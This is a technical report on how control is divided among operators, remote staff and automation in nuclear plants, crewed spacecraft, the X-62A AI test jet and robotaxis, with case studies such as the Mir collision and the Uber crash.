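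An intruder could use the transfer switches to take control from a crew that can still run the plant. Westinghouse left the access panel unlocked, presumably so that nobody would need to find a key during a fire, and relied on alarms and restricted access to the workstation. The cockpit door posed the same dilemma, because a lock that stops an intruder can also delay someone who needs to get in. Reactor operators have more time than an airline crew to respond to the alarm, and they can still shut down the reactor with their trip buttons after control has been transferred.

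#### Electrical isolation

Transfer switches must work together with electrical isolation devices, which pass a signal but block a damaging current. The *U.S. EPR Final Safety Analysis Report* covers a pressurised-water reactor that Areva proposed for the US market but nobody built there. The design isolates the control room from the shutdown station, and isolates the four electrical divisions that supply the controls from one another. The divisions are in separate buildings, so one fire should not reach them all.

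#### The time between rooms

While the operators are walking to the other room, nobody is in control. The International Electrotechnical Commission addresses this in IEC's *Nuclear power plants* (2016), its standard for what it calls supplementary control rooms. Designers must work out how long the reactor will stay safe unattended and compare that with the time needed to reach the room and start using it:

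time safe unattended > time to leave + time to walk + time to take control

If these steps took 2, 6 and 7 minutes, for example, the reactor would have to stay safe by itself for more than 15 minutes. The comparison should use a slow crew and a blocked corridor, because an average time would be too short for many real evacuations. Automatic cooling like the AP1000's makes the condition much easier to meet.

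Operators may also have to leave before they can trip the reactor. At the Haddam Neck plant in Connecticut in 1997, a camera flash set off a fire detector, and the system released Halon, a fire-suppressing gas, into the control room. The operators fled within seconds. Lochbaum recounts that for 35 minutes they watched the controls through a window and darted back in to answer alarms. The reactor had already shut down permanently, so the event did not test remote shutdown. At a running plant, someone might have had to trip the reactor from the shutdown station or the switchgear.

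### How the backup can fail

A control-room fire can damage the shutdown station's circuits before an operator reaches it. For example, the fire might short-circuit a cooling valve's wiring and blow a fuse. When the operator turns the transfer switch at the station, the switch disconnects the burnt wires, but the valve still won't move because the blown fuse has cut power to its controls. A separate fuse that comes into use only after the transfer would prevent this.

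The NRC's *Issue 147* covers interactions between the control room and the shutdown panel. A study for the agency had identified fires that could lead to a core melt between once in 100,000 and once in a million reactor-years, if undamaged safety systems also happened to fail. The possible faults included lost power, a damaged transfer switch that left no one able to control some equipment, and false signals that opened valves and let coolant escape.

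At three plants, a control-room fire could have caused short circuits affecting between 15 and 37 of the motor-driven valves needed for shutdown. The motors had no protection against overheating, so they could have burned out before anyone transferred control. At the Waterford plant in Louisiana, wrongly installed isolation switches could have caused a short circuit.

To estimate the risk, the NRC used one accident sequence from the LaSalle plant in Illinois. It multiplied the yearly frequency of a severe control-room fire by the probability that the high- and low-pressure cooling systems would then fail:

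2.2 × 10⁻⁴ × 3.5 × 10⁻² = 7.7 × 10⁻⁶

That is one core melt in about 130,000 reactor-years. If all 134 plants in the agency's cost estimate had this risk, a core melt would occur at one of them about every 970 years.

Better procedures and training would reduce the estimate by about 36 percent, to 4.91 × 10⁻⁶. The analysts assumed that other operator errors would become 30 percent less likely. They also assumed that operators without the new procedures would always fail to use the condensate system, while trained operators would fail only two times in a thousand. These figures came largely from judgement. The assumption that operators without the new procedures would always fail looks pessimistic, because the Browns Ferry operators had used that system in 1975.

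Even so, the assumption can't account for most of the estimated risk. Making the failure 500 times less likely removed at most 36 percent of the total. The rest came from sequences in which the condensate system would not have helped enough, so training alone could not replace sound wiring.

The NRC estimated the cost of guidance, inspections and repairs at about $12.4 million for the whole industry and gave the issue medium priority. It expected the safety significance to vary greatly from plant to plant and thought a single solution for all of them was unlikely to be cost-effective. Plants were already due for individual reviews of fire and other external hazards, so the agency wrote guidance for the staff who would assess those reviews.

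#### Faults that testing missed

The Columbia plant in Washington State had a simpler fault. Its shutdown panel had switches and instruments for a steam-driven pump that returns water to the reactor, but the designers had left out the power supply for the control circuit of the pump's turbine. The reactor started up in 1984, and the owner reported the error on May 21, 1992. Periodic tests over those eight years had not revealed that the pump might fail to work from the panel.

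Lochbaum lists similar faults at other plants.

| Plant | Reported or discovered | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Hatch, Georgia | 1995 | Five valves would not open from the panel, although they had passed tests for years |
| Brunswick, North Carolina | 2002 | One short circuit could blow all the panel's power supply fuses |
| Duane Arnold, Iowa | 2005 | A control-room fire could lead to the panel losing power |
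| Peach Bottom, Pennsylvania | 2015 | A disconnected wire stopped the panel from opening a cooling valve |

At Peach Bottom, the tests had not included opening the valve from the panel. At Hatch, workers found the faults only when they began using a revised test. The earlier formula for hidden faults, p ≈ λτ/2, assumes each test is complete. If a test never uses the faulty wire, more frequent testing doesn't make the panel more reliable.

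Lochbaum concludes that a shutdown panel would "probably not" work when needed. But his list shows only that some panels have failed, because it does not count those that worked. He also found no record of a large safety or security exercise in which operators practised abandoning the control room, although his search would not have covered all their routine training. More worryingly, he reports that in the mid-1980s the superintendent in charge of operators at Grand Gulf in Mississippi could not find the panel when NRC inspectors asked to see it.

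### Controls that do not depend on the protection software

Moving to another room does not help if both rooms send their commands through the same faulty protection software. The EPR's designers therefore added hardwired controls, which connect switches to equipment without using that software. From the control room, operators can use them to trip the reactor and to start or stop 20 safety functions, such as emergency feedwater to the steam generators. Another set of switches blocks commands from the plant's ordinary automation so that they don't conflict with the operators' commands.

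These controls provide dissimilar redundancy, but they depend on a person noticing that the automatic protection has failed. That may take minutes, so the controls are better suited to accidents that develop slowly than to those that need a response within seconds.

The shutdown station has far fewer hardwired controls than the main control room. The *U.S. EPR Final Safety Analysis Report* lists 11: a reactor trip, six resets that cancel safety actions already under way, and four that signal to the protection system which conditions apply. None of them starts any of the 20 safety functions. According to the report, operators respond to a failure of the protection software only from the main control room.

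The AP1000 has a similar gap. Turning its transfer switches disconnects the control room's diverse controls, which back up the main protection system, and the workstation's dedicated switches send their commands through that system. Each design can therefore cope with an evacuation or a software failure, but may struggle with both at once.

If a severe control-room fire and a software failure were independent, they would coincide about once in 45 million reactor-years, based on the NRC's frequency for such fires and an assumed software failure rate of one in 10,000 demands. The real risk could be higher, because a fire might damage sensors and give the software a combination of readings that nobody had tested.

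### The shift technical advisor

The nuclear industry also has an observer who can only watch and advise. The NRC introduced the shift technical advisor after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979. The accident began when the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor rose and opened a relief valve, which failed to close and let coolant escape. A light on the control panel went out when the valve received the signal to close, whether or not it had closed. The operators saw a high water level in one part of the system and thought there was too much coolant, so they reduced the emergency flow that had started automatically.

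The plant's automatic protection had acted correctly, but the people in the control room overrode it. More than two hours later, a supervisor who had just arrived suspected the valve was leaking, and an operator closed another valve to stop the leak. By then the core was badly damaged, and about half of it eventually melted.

The shift technical advisor was meant to provide that kind of fresh judgement on every shift. Advisors had a degree or equivalent education in engineering or science, and training in how the plant behaves during accidents. They assessed the plant's condition and reported to the shift supervisor. Because they did not operate the controls, they could consider the plant as a whole while the operators dealt with individual alarms and valves, and they could not act directly on a wrong judgement.

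However, an advisor might understand a problem in time and still fail to persuade a supervisor with more authority and experience. An advisor with different training is less likely to repeat the operators' mistake, but the operators may be less willing to listen to someone who has never run the plant.

In 1985 the NRC allowed plants to combine the advisor's role with that of a senior operator. This gives someone with engineering knowledge the authority to use it. But if that person is busy directing the response, the crew may lose the independent view that the advisor was meant to provide.

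### Operating small reactors from a distance

Developers of microreactors, which produce from a few kilowatts to tens of megawatts, want to run several of them from one distant control room so that sites such as remote communities and military bases need fewer staff. Current US rules require large plants to keep a minimum number of licensed operators on site for every shift.

The NRC has started to change this. Its Part 53 rules, finalised in 2026, include a category for plants that can deal with accidents without human action, as the law firm Perkins Coie explains. Operators at such plants can work under a general licence instead of individual ones. On May 1, 2026, the agency also proposed Part 57, rules for microreactors and other reactors of similar risk. According to the NRC's *Proposed Part 57*, applicants could include designs and procedures for operating a reactor from off site or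 autonomously.

The NRC's proposed Part 57 would cover only reactors with limited potential for harm. National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* gives two conditions. An accident must not expose a person at the site boundary to more than 1 rem of radiation, about three times what a US resident receives from natural sources in a year. The reactor must also contain no more than 10 tonnes of uranium, thorium and plutonium, partly to limit its decay heat.

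These conditions matter more to the safety case than the quality of the data link. If a reactor can shut down and cool itself, losing the remote operator may only interrupt electricity production. A false command could still do harm, so the link needs protection against forged or corrupted commands even if the reactor can safely lose the connection. Equipment at the reactor would have to reject any command that could take the reactor outside safe limits, without relying on the distant control room.

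POWER Magazine reports that a single licensed operator could oversee a whole fleet under Part 57. Suppose one operator watches ten reactors and each needs her full attention 1 percent of the time. If those periods were independent, the probability that two or more reactors needed her at once would be

1 − 0.99¹⁰ − 10 × 0.01 × 0.99⁹ ≈ 0.0043

or about 37 hours a year. A storm, a failed software update or an attack on the control centre could affect all ten together, which would make the overlap much worse. A fleet operator would therefore need colleagues on call, unless the reactors could safely wait.

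#### Trials so far

In July 2026, researchers at Purdue University in Indiana used an automated system to adjust the power of their research reactor, PUR-1, through a cloud connection and an extra control mechanism, according to SlashGear's *The US' First Digital Nuclear Reactor Is Carrying Out 'First-Of-A-Kind Experiments'*. Patel (2026) reports in *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* that the engineers describe it as the first US experiment to change a reactor's power remotely and automatically in real time.

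PUR-1 produces only enough power for about ten microwave ovens, according to Tomorrow's World Today's *U.S.'s Only All-Digital Nuclear Reactor Begins Advanced Testing*. If that is about 10 kilowatts, the decay heat an hour after shutdown would be at most about 100 watts, about as much as an old light bulb gives off. The experiment shows that remote power control can work, but it barely tests the problem of removing decay heat, which influences how large plants design their shutdown stations.

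The Purdue team also plans to test quantum encryption on the reactor's signals. The team calls the method unbreakable, but it would not stop an intruder who controlled the remote operator's computer.

An earlier trial involved larger equipment but no nuclear fuel. Alivisatos (2023), in *Evaluating Remote Operations for Advanced Nuclear Reactor Control*, describes a demonstration that connected a control room in Alameda, California, to a test unit Kairos Power had built in Albuquerque, New Mexico, with test directors and engineers at both sites. She concluded that remote operation was technically feasible, but a separate study using simulated plants showed that training, communication and workload were all challenges.

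A presidential order requires the NRC to issue the final version of Part 57 by November 23, 2026, according to the NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026). The NRC asked for comments on remote and autonomous operation, and according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Part 57*, whether the rule works will depend partly on the assumptions behind both. Developers can test some of those assumptions by cutting the control link to a running prototype and measuring how long it stays safe with nobody in control.

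## How do spacecraft divide control between crew, ground and onboard computers?

On a spacecraft that carries NASA astronauts, computers usually do most of the flying. The crew must be able to override them and steer by hand, and mission control must be able to send some commands from Earth. During launch, the computers, the crew and the ground can each start an emergency escape. NASA's requirements come closest to making the three-way division official, although they don't give anyone the main job of watching.

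### What the crew and the ground must be able to do

NASA (2023) published the requirements in a technical standard for human-rating, the process of showing that a spacecraft is safe enough to carry people. NASA copied them unchanged from an older directive. Bayt's deep-space requirements, discussed earlier for their rule on single failures, repeat most of them.

The crew must be able to monitor, operate and control any part of the spacecraft if this is necessary for the mission, or would prevent a catastrophe or an abort (an early return to Earth after a serious failure). People outside the spacecraft must be able to do the same under the same conditions. Neither group has to control every part directly. For example, an astronaut probably couldn't work the individual valves that feed an engine, but could use a throttle that moves several valves together.

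NASA wants remote control because the crew are sometimes unavailable, for instance when they have all moved to another spacecraft. But NASA doesn't require constant radio contact, and the crew must not depend on it. Without help from Earth, the spacecraft must perform every function that keeps the crew alive, and the crew must be able to abandon the mission and come home from Earth orbit or lunar orbit. NASA calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning independence from Earth and not from people, so an astronaut closing a valve by hand counts as autonomous.

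Distance is one reason for this rule. A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, so a controller on Earth can't see the effect of a command there until at least 2.6 seconds after sending it. Bayt allows an exception for hazards that develop slowly, if the crew have another spacecraft to return in.

#### Overriding the software

The crew must be able to override high-level automation, including automatic aborts and mode changes, unless switching to manual control would cause a catastrophe. Suppose a capsule would tumble and burn up during re-entry if its software stopped steering for two seconds. If switching to manual control interrupted steering for that long, it would be more dangerous than most of the faults it could correct.

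The FAA's override condition for optionally piloted aircraft has no such exception. NASA's version is more realistic for a spacecraft, but it leaves designers some room to argue that a particular override is too dangerous to provide. NASA's technical authorities, who work independently of the project's managers, have to agree on how the project meets the requirement.

The crew must also be able to steer the spacecraft along any path that its flight control system can produce, not just choose from options prepared by the guidance software. At a minimum, they must be able to bypass that software and send commands directly to the flight control system. NASA considers a separate flight control system more robust, because the crew could still steer if the main one had a fault.

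NASA notes that a crew can't safely fly a spacecraft manually without displays, video, windows or another way to see what it is doing and how it responds. The spacecraft must also be easy to fly by hand, scoring 1 to 3 on the Cooper-Harper scale, which test pilots use to rate handling from 1 (best) to 10.

#### A backup for the software

A single software error could make all four of the Space Shuttle's main flight computers fail. A fifth computer ran independently written software for launch and re-entry, and the crew could switch to it. In a review of changes to its human-rating rules, NASA traces its later requirement for backup flight software to this design. NASA introduced the requirement in 2003, allowed alternatives in 2005, and since 2008 has required only some way of dealing with dangerous software behaviour.

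Engineers on NASA's Constellation programme decided that the Ares rocket didn't need backup software, because its flight was short and its software relatively simple. For the Orion capsule, they wanted a backup with different hardware and software. It would do only enough to keep the crew alive until someone could restore the main software. They also planned for the crew to have air, communications and essential power without any computer, and to control the capsule's roll by hand in an emergency re-entry.

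### Why the crew may not steer early in a launch

NASA allows an exception to manual steering while a rocket climbs through the atmosphere, which it defines as roughly the first 100,000 feet. The rocket must stay close to a precise path and angle, or the air may overheat it or break it apart. Steering by hand has no benefit if the crew's only safe choice is to follow the guidance software's instructions.

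The Saturn rockets and the Shuttle let their crews steer during launch, but no crew ever did so in flight. Flight rules barred Shuttle crews from steering for the first 90 seconds, and this backup would have been least useful when the forces on the rocket were greatest. Its lack of use doesn't prove that it was worthless, since crews rarely need any particular backup.

Early in a launch, the onboard computers may have sole control of steering, while the crew and the ground can only stop the flight.

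### Three ways to start a launch abort

A launch abort separates the capsule from the rocket and brings the crew back to Earth. NASA requires this option from the launch pad until the spacecraft reaches orbit, including after a complete loss of thrust or steering. The onboard computers must start an abort automatically when they detect an imminent catastrophic failure. The crew and the ground must each be able to start one too. *'Human-rating' document hits the Web with new name* (Clark, 2010) reports the same three-way arrangement in NASA's requirements for commercial flights to the International Space Station.

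The crew, the ground and the onboard computers can each act alone, so this is an OR rule. The computers are fastest, but NASA expects the crew and the ground to have more data. The table gives some examples.

| Problem | Likely to act first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An engine is about to explode | Computers | A person might not react within a second |
| Smoke fills the cabin | Crew | They can see and smell it |
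| A fault develops slowly in a part that the abort software doesn't monitor | Ground | Specialists can study the data |
| The rocket veers towards a town | Ground | A safety officer may have to destroy it |

A ground command to destroy the rocket could kill the crew if it took effect immediately. NASA therefore requires the command to trigger an abort automatically and to delay the destruction long enough for the capsule to get away.

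A Soyuz launch attempt in September 1983 shows the value of having more than one way to start an abort. Shortly before lift-off, fire broke out at the base of the rocket and burned through cables that the automatic escape system needed. The two cosmonauts could not start the escape themselves, so controllers on the ground started it by radio, and the capsule pulled clear seconds before the rocket exploded. Two controllers had to press separate buttons, which guarded against a needless abort but used up some of the little time left.

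NASA counts three catastrophic failures of crewed rockets during launch or on the pad, one Shuttle and two Soyuz, and credits the abort system with saving both Soyuz crews. The count is one short, because Soyuz crews survived launch failures in 1975, 1983 and 2018. Even so, NASA doesn't let designers count a launch abort towards the requirement to tolerate a single failure, since an abort may save the crew from an exploding rocket but doesn't prevent the explosion.

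#### The cost of a needless abort

An abort is dangerous in itself, so giving three parties the power to start one has a cost. In the requirements that Clark described, the probability of losing the crew during launch could be no more than one in 1,000. Suppose a rocket fails catastrophically on one launch in 100 and an abort saves the crew nine times in ten. The risk is then

0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001

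which just meets the limit. Now suppose that the computers, the crew and the ground each cause a needless abort once in 1,000 launches, and that 5 percent of these kill the crew. That adds

3 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00015

or 15 percent to the risk. The crew and the ground account for two-thirds of this, or 0.0001. Giving them the power to abort would still be worthwhile if it saved the crew in more than 1 percent of rocket failures. These probabilities are invented, but they show why an OR rule can make sense even when a false alarm is dangerous.

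NASA requires that the crew be able to override the automatic system, which gives some protection against needless aborts. The override helps if the crew already know that a sensor is faulty, but much less if the computers act within a second of a false reading.

The spacecraft must also tolerate at least one accidental action by any operator, including someone in mission control, without a catastrophe. This must hold even if part of the system has already failed. Designers could meet the requirement with a covered switch or a two-step command. A needless abort that everyone survived might not count as a catastrophe, though, so designers need to guard against it separately.

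NASA's 2003 rules went further and required protection against any two human errors. The astronauts' office objected that similar protection on the International Space Station had been overbearing and had done little for safety. The office argued that accidental actions were the main problem, and that guarding against every other kind of error complicated the system and caused new mistakes.

### The collision with Mir

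On June 25, 1997, Vasily Tsibliyev, the commander aboard the Russian space station Mir, was steering an uncrewed Progress cargo craft by remote control when it hit the station and punctured the hull. His controls and radio link worked, but he had no reliable way to tell how far away the craft was or how fast it was approaching.

*Collision in Space*, an analysis from a NASA human-factors laboratory, describes how Progress craft docked with Mir. They normally docked automatically using Kurs, a Ukrainian radar system that had become expensive after the Soviet Union broke up. Russia wanted to know whether it could rely more on Toru, the manual backup. Toru consisted of two hand controllers on Mir, a radio link to the Progress's thrusters, and a television picture from a camera on the Progress. Cosmonauts had previously used Toru to take control within 200 metres of the station, and the flight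 rules set a limit of 1 kilometre.

In a test that March, Tsibliyev took over at 8 kilometres, but the television picture failed. He steered using sightings through the windows, and the crew guessed that the craft missed Mir by 30 to 200 metres. The radar may have interfered with the picture, so ground controllers had it switched off for the June test. This also left the crew without distance and speed readings.

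Toru was a poor backup for Kurs at long range. The operator might lose the picture while the radar was on, but turning it off left him without measured distance or speed. A designer who treated the two systems as independent would have overestimated the chance that at least one would work.

#### Judging speed from a picture

Tsibliyev took over at 6 kilometres, with the Progress approaching at about 6.5 metres a second instead of the planned 5. He had to judge its speed from how quickly Mir grew on the screen. At a distance r and a speed v, the image grows over a short time t by a fraction of roughly

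v × t / r

At 6 kilometres, the station's image would have grown by about 1.1 percent in ten seconds at the actual speed and 0.8 percent at the planned speed. Tsibliyev had to notice this difference on a blurry, low-contrast screen with clouds moving behind the station. Controllers had also told him to save fuel for a later inspection flight, which may have made him reluctant to brake.

He realised that the craft was going too fast when it was about 250 metres away, a minute before the collision. He braked continuously and tried to steer it below the station, but it struck at about 3 metres a second. If he braked steadily, the craft was doing about 5.3 metres a second when he began and needed roughly 370 metres to stop. He would have had to start braking about 20 seconds earlier to stop in time. This is a rough estimate because the distances and times are rounded, but a simple display of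 distance and speed could have warned him early enough.

The crew had about 28 minutes before falling air pressure would force them to leave. The flight engineer, Aleksandr Lazutkin, had seen the impact through a window and knew which module was leaking. The crew cut the cables running through its hatch and sealed it off in about 11 minutes.

#### Practice and blame

Tsibliyev had a reputation as one of the best Toru operators, but he had last trained on a simulator four months earlier, and Mir had none aboard. He had only two days of rest in those four months, and part of his pay depended on completing planned tasks. The test also used an unfamiliar approach path.

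A Russian inquiry blamed Tsibliyev and Lazutkin "beyond any doubt", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beleaguered Mir Crewmen May Be Fined in Accident* (1997). In August, two days after returning to Earth, Tsibliyev had answered similar accusations in the media by telling a news conference that "a scapegoat can always be found". RSC Energia, the company responsible for Mir, also put most of the blame on Tsibliyev, the commander. It found that he had braked late, failed to cancel the craft's sideways drift, and continued the approach when he should have put safety first, according to *Valery Ryumin's Comments at the STS-86 FRR (Flight Readiness Review)* (Ryumin, 1997).

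But Ryumin admitted that ground staff had agreed to leave Lazutkin out of the operation, partly because Tsibliyev had done well in simulations. This removed a second person who might have noticed the mistake, and it makes the inquiry's decision to blame Lazutkin look unfair. Energia planned to include the flight engineer in future.

Simulations after the crash partly support both sides. Many other manoeuvres would have avoided the collision, as would doing nothing, so Tsibliyev's final commands probably made things worse. But some other cosmonauts who tried a similar approach in a simulator also hit the station or missed the docking port, and one who succeeded had partly ignored the instructions. Many of those tests simulated a craft with badly distributed cargo, which made it harder to control than the real one, so Tsibliyev's task may have been easier than the results suggest.

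The ground was also a poor backup. NASA Watch published a request for information about why controllers had allowed the approach outside radio contact with the ground and without radar data for the crew. A joint US-Russian commission recommended against repeating such an approach unless the crew had distance and speed readings and adequate simulator training, according to NASA's *International Space Station Phase 1 Program Joint Final Report*.

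After the collision, the crew and ground controllers worked together to stop Mir from spinning. The American astronaut Michael Foale estimated how fast it was spinning by holding his thumb against the stars in a window. NASA's *Progress Collision* recounts that he and Lazutkin radioed the estimate to Moscow, where controllers fired the station's engines.

NASA now requires that a crew can monitor an uncrewed spacecraft approaching them and, at a minimum, order it to stop, continue or move away. Deciding to order it away is simpler than judging how hard to brake, though the crew still have to notice the danger in time. Under Bayt's requirements, the crew must keep this control after docking until the two spacecraft are safely flying as one.

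### Manual control on Starliner in 2024

On June 6, 2024, five of the 28 small manoeuvring thrusters on Boeing's Starliner capsule stopped working as it approached the International Space Station on its first flight with people aboard. The astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, had tested the manual controls earlier in the flight. They flew the capsule by hand near the station while controllers on the ground test-fired the thrusters and recovered four of them. Starliner docked later that day.

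Starliner's crew could hold the capsule steady while the ground worked on the thruster fault. But their hand controls used the same thrusters as the software, so manual control couldn't have saved them if too many thrusters had failed. NASA wasn't confident enough in the thrusters to bring the astronauts home in Starliner. The capsule landed automatically in New Mexico without them in September 2024, and they returned in a SpaceX Dragon in March 2025.

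## How is control divided when AI flies or drives with people aboard?

When AI flies or drives with people aboard, one of those people can usually take over or at least stop the vehicle, while staff elsewhere choose tasks, give advice or end a test. The X-62A test jet follows this division closely. Robotaxi companies have gradually moved the supervisor out of the driver's seat, which leaves more to the software and to remote staff who may each serve dozens of cars.

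### The X-62A

The X-62A is a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School in California has used for more than 20 years to try out flight control systems. In late 2022, the Air Force and DARPA, the US military's research agency, installed machine-learned software in it. Engineers train such software through practice, often in simulators, instead of writing a rule for every situation, so they can't easily predict everything it will do.

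*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) describes how such a test could divide control. In its hypothetical flight, machine-learned software steers the X-62A or a similar Learjet into formation behind another aircraft.

| Position | Powers |
|---|---|
| Safety pilot, in the front seat of the X-62A | Fly the aircraft, take over from the software at any time |
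| Test engineer, in the back seat | Switch the software on and off, adjust its settings, warn the pilot |
| Control room | Choose the tests, end them, talk to the pilots by radio |
| Pilot of the lead aircraft | Stop the test |

The link to the ground carries voice and data but no steering commands. The ground, the lead aircraft and the test aircraft can each stop the test without the others' agreement. The safety pilot has the final say on safety.

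#### The automatic limits

The X-62A also has an automatic safeguard that engineers proved in the late 1990s and left unchanged when they installed the AI. The safeguard monitors more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. When the aircraft approaches one, a "safety trip" disengages the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, found the trips "disconcerting" because the aircraft still seems to be going wrong for a moment before it recovers.

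The limits that disconnect the software protect the crew as well as the aircraft. Both people aboard feel the same forces, so a turn violent enough to make the pilot black out could affect the engineer too. Staff in the control room would notice but could not fly the aircraft. The limits therefore have to disconnect the software before the crew lose consciousness, while the pilot can still take control.

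Hobbs and colleagues say the trips may monitor measurements such as airspeed, roll and the angle at which the wings meet the air. These all concern the aircraft's own motion, so trips based on them would not detect another aircraft ahead. The planned test therefore adds a separate program to prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside its permitted area, with the safety pilot as a backup.

The pilot's takeover does not depend on the AI, but it does depend on other parts of the system. In Hobbs and colleagues' diagram, the pilot's request for control and the automatic trips go through the same monitor and selector switch. A fault in either part could block both the request and the trips. The real aircraft may be wired differently, but these shared parts need to be much more reliable than the software they disconnect.

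#### What the unused switch shows

In September 2023, the X-62A's software flew practice dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the safety pilots could disengage the AI independently but never had to during the dogfights. The programme included 21 test flights and changes to more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software.

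This is good evidence that the software could fly hard manoeuvres without alarming an expert who was ready to stop it. But if the pilot needs the switch on a fraction p of flights, the chance of not needing it on any of n flights is (1 − p)ⁿ. Even if all 21 flights had been dogfights, a p of 13 percent would give

(1 − 0.13)²¹ ≈ 0.05

So even if the true rate were about one flight in eight, a clean record would occur about one time in twenty. The team also changed the software between flights, so the record covers more than one version. The software may also have exceeded its limits without the pilot using the switch, because an automatic trip could have acted first. Kohler does not report the number of automatic trips.

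The switch may also be too slow for some dangers. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was their closing speed and they were flying straight at each other, they would have collided 1.1 seconds later, which is shorter than most average takeover times measured in cars. The team reduced this risk by testing defensive manoeuvres before nose-to-nose attacks.

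#### The 2026 tests

In tests that ended in April 2026, the X-62A's software used a real infrared sensor to intercept a crewed T-38 training jet. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*, people had locked on to the target while the AI flew in the earlier dogfights, but the AI did both in these tests. Neither account mentions whether a safety pilot had to intervene.

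Giving the AI the sensor also gives the safety pilot more to supervise. A pilot can feel a dangerous turn, and the automatic limits can prevent one, but a smooth approach to the wrong aircraft might not alert the pilot or trigger the limits. The crew would need to see which target the software had chosen.

A parallel programme that April tested stricter rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users, as described by Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe one way to enforce such limits without switching the pilot or the AI off. Their program, Guardrails, repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre now, such as returning to level flight. If that manoeuvre would keep the aircraft within all its limits, the aircraft still has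 a way out. As the margin shrinks, Guardrails mixes in more of the backup command. In its simplest form, the mixture is

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

where λ rises from 0, which leaves the pilot's command unchanged, to 1, which replaces it completely. Suppose the pilot lowers the nose by 10 degrees a second near the minimum altitude, and the backup would raise it by 5. With λ at 0.5, the nose still falls by 2.5 degrees a second, but with λ at 1 it rises by 5. Guardrails avoids the danger of averaging two conflicting commands because the backup command takes over fully at the limit.

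In 14 test scenarios over five X-62A flights, Guardrails kept the aircraft within its limits, even when the pilot deliberately tried to exceed them. It was supervising a human pilot in these tests, not an AI. Guardrails reverses the FAA's rule for optionally piloted aircraft, because the software overrides the pilot near a limit. This is useful if the limit is right, but a wrong altitude setting could cause the software to override a pilot who is flying safely. The crew would be able to switch off the version that Hobbs and colleagues describe.

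### Where a robotaxi's supervisor sits

Robotaxis carry paying passengers, who have no training and usually no driving controls, so the company has to decide where to put its own supervisor, if it has one.

| Supervisor's position | What the supervisor can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's seat | Steer, brake and accelerate | The supervisor may stop paying attention |
| Front passenger seat | Stop the car | A stop may leave the car in danger |
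| Following car | Watch, and reach the taxi once it has stopped | Other traffic may separate the cars |
| Remote station | Answer questions, suggest a path, sometimes drive slowly | The link may fail, and other cars may need help |

#### The driver's seat and the Uber crash

A supervisor in the driver's seat has the most control, but only while she watches the road. On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB reported in 2019 that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path correctly. The car's operator was looking at her phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

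Uber had already removed two other safeguards. It had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the test software was driving, and some months before the crash it had cut the crew from two operators to one. The NTSB found that the smaller crew left the remaining operator with more to do and removed a protection against complacency. The agency named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, and also criticised Uber's risk assessment, operator supervision and safety culture.

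We can't conclude from one crash that a second operator would have prevented it. The second operator's main job had been to follow the software on a screen and record its behaviour, and social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when working in a group, might have weakened their check on the first operator. But in most social loafing experiments, partners could not see each other's work, while someone in the next seat could have seen the first operator's phone and objected.

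#### Tesla's passenger-seat monitors

When Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, it put employees in the front passenger seat with a button that stopped the car. Electrek's *Awkward Tesla Robotaxi incident proves they are putting optics over safety* argues that Tesla gave up useful options for the sake of appearances, since a monitor in the driver's seat could also steer around a problem. In one case, a robotaxi could not complete a left turn and got stuck in traffic, and the monitor had to get out among moving cars and walk around to the driver's seat.

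Electrek has criticised the service repeatedly, but its point about the controls is sound. If a car's software misjudges the gap while turning left across oncoming traffic, stopping could leave the passengers in the path of another vehicle, while accelerating might get them clear. A stop button protects best against hitting something ahead at low speed. Giving the monitor only a stop button also means they can't swerve into someone by mistake, an advantage Electrek leaves out.

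Tesla does not seem to have answered the argument directly. In its March 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, the company called the service fully autonomous and did not mention the monitors.

Tesla put its Robotaxi safety monitor in the driver's seat when it extended the service to highways on September 1, 2025, according to Electrek's *Tesla moves ‘Robotaxi’ safety monitor from passenger to driver’s seat*. Higher speeds are an obvious reason, since stopping in a fast lane is dangerous. But a Texas law with stricter requirements for driverless vehicles took effect the same day. Electrek suggests that having a supervisor in the driver's seat let Tesla avoid those requirements, though the timing fits both explanations.

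In January 2026, Tesla began running some Austin robotaxis with no employee inside. *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin ‘Without Safety Monitors’ Are Accompanied by Cars* (Hurd, 2026) reports that cars carrying monitors followed these taxis. It does not describe any way for the monitors to stop a taxi. If they had no way to do so, they could report a problem or help after a stop, but not prevent a crash.

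Most of Tesla's roughly 50 Austin robotaxis still had a monitor in the front passenger seat around the start of April 2026, according to TechSpot. In the San Francisco Bay Area, Tesla kept an employee in the driver's seat because California did not allow the Austin arrangement.

### Remote advice and remote driving

In February 2026, Markey asked seven companies about the staff who help their vehicles from a distance. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, replied that its staff can only offer information or advice, and that a truck acts on a suggestion only if it can do so safely. May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Waymo and Zoox described similar arrangements. The industry calls this remote assistance and distinguishes it from remote driving, in which a person operates the steering, brakes and accelerator.

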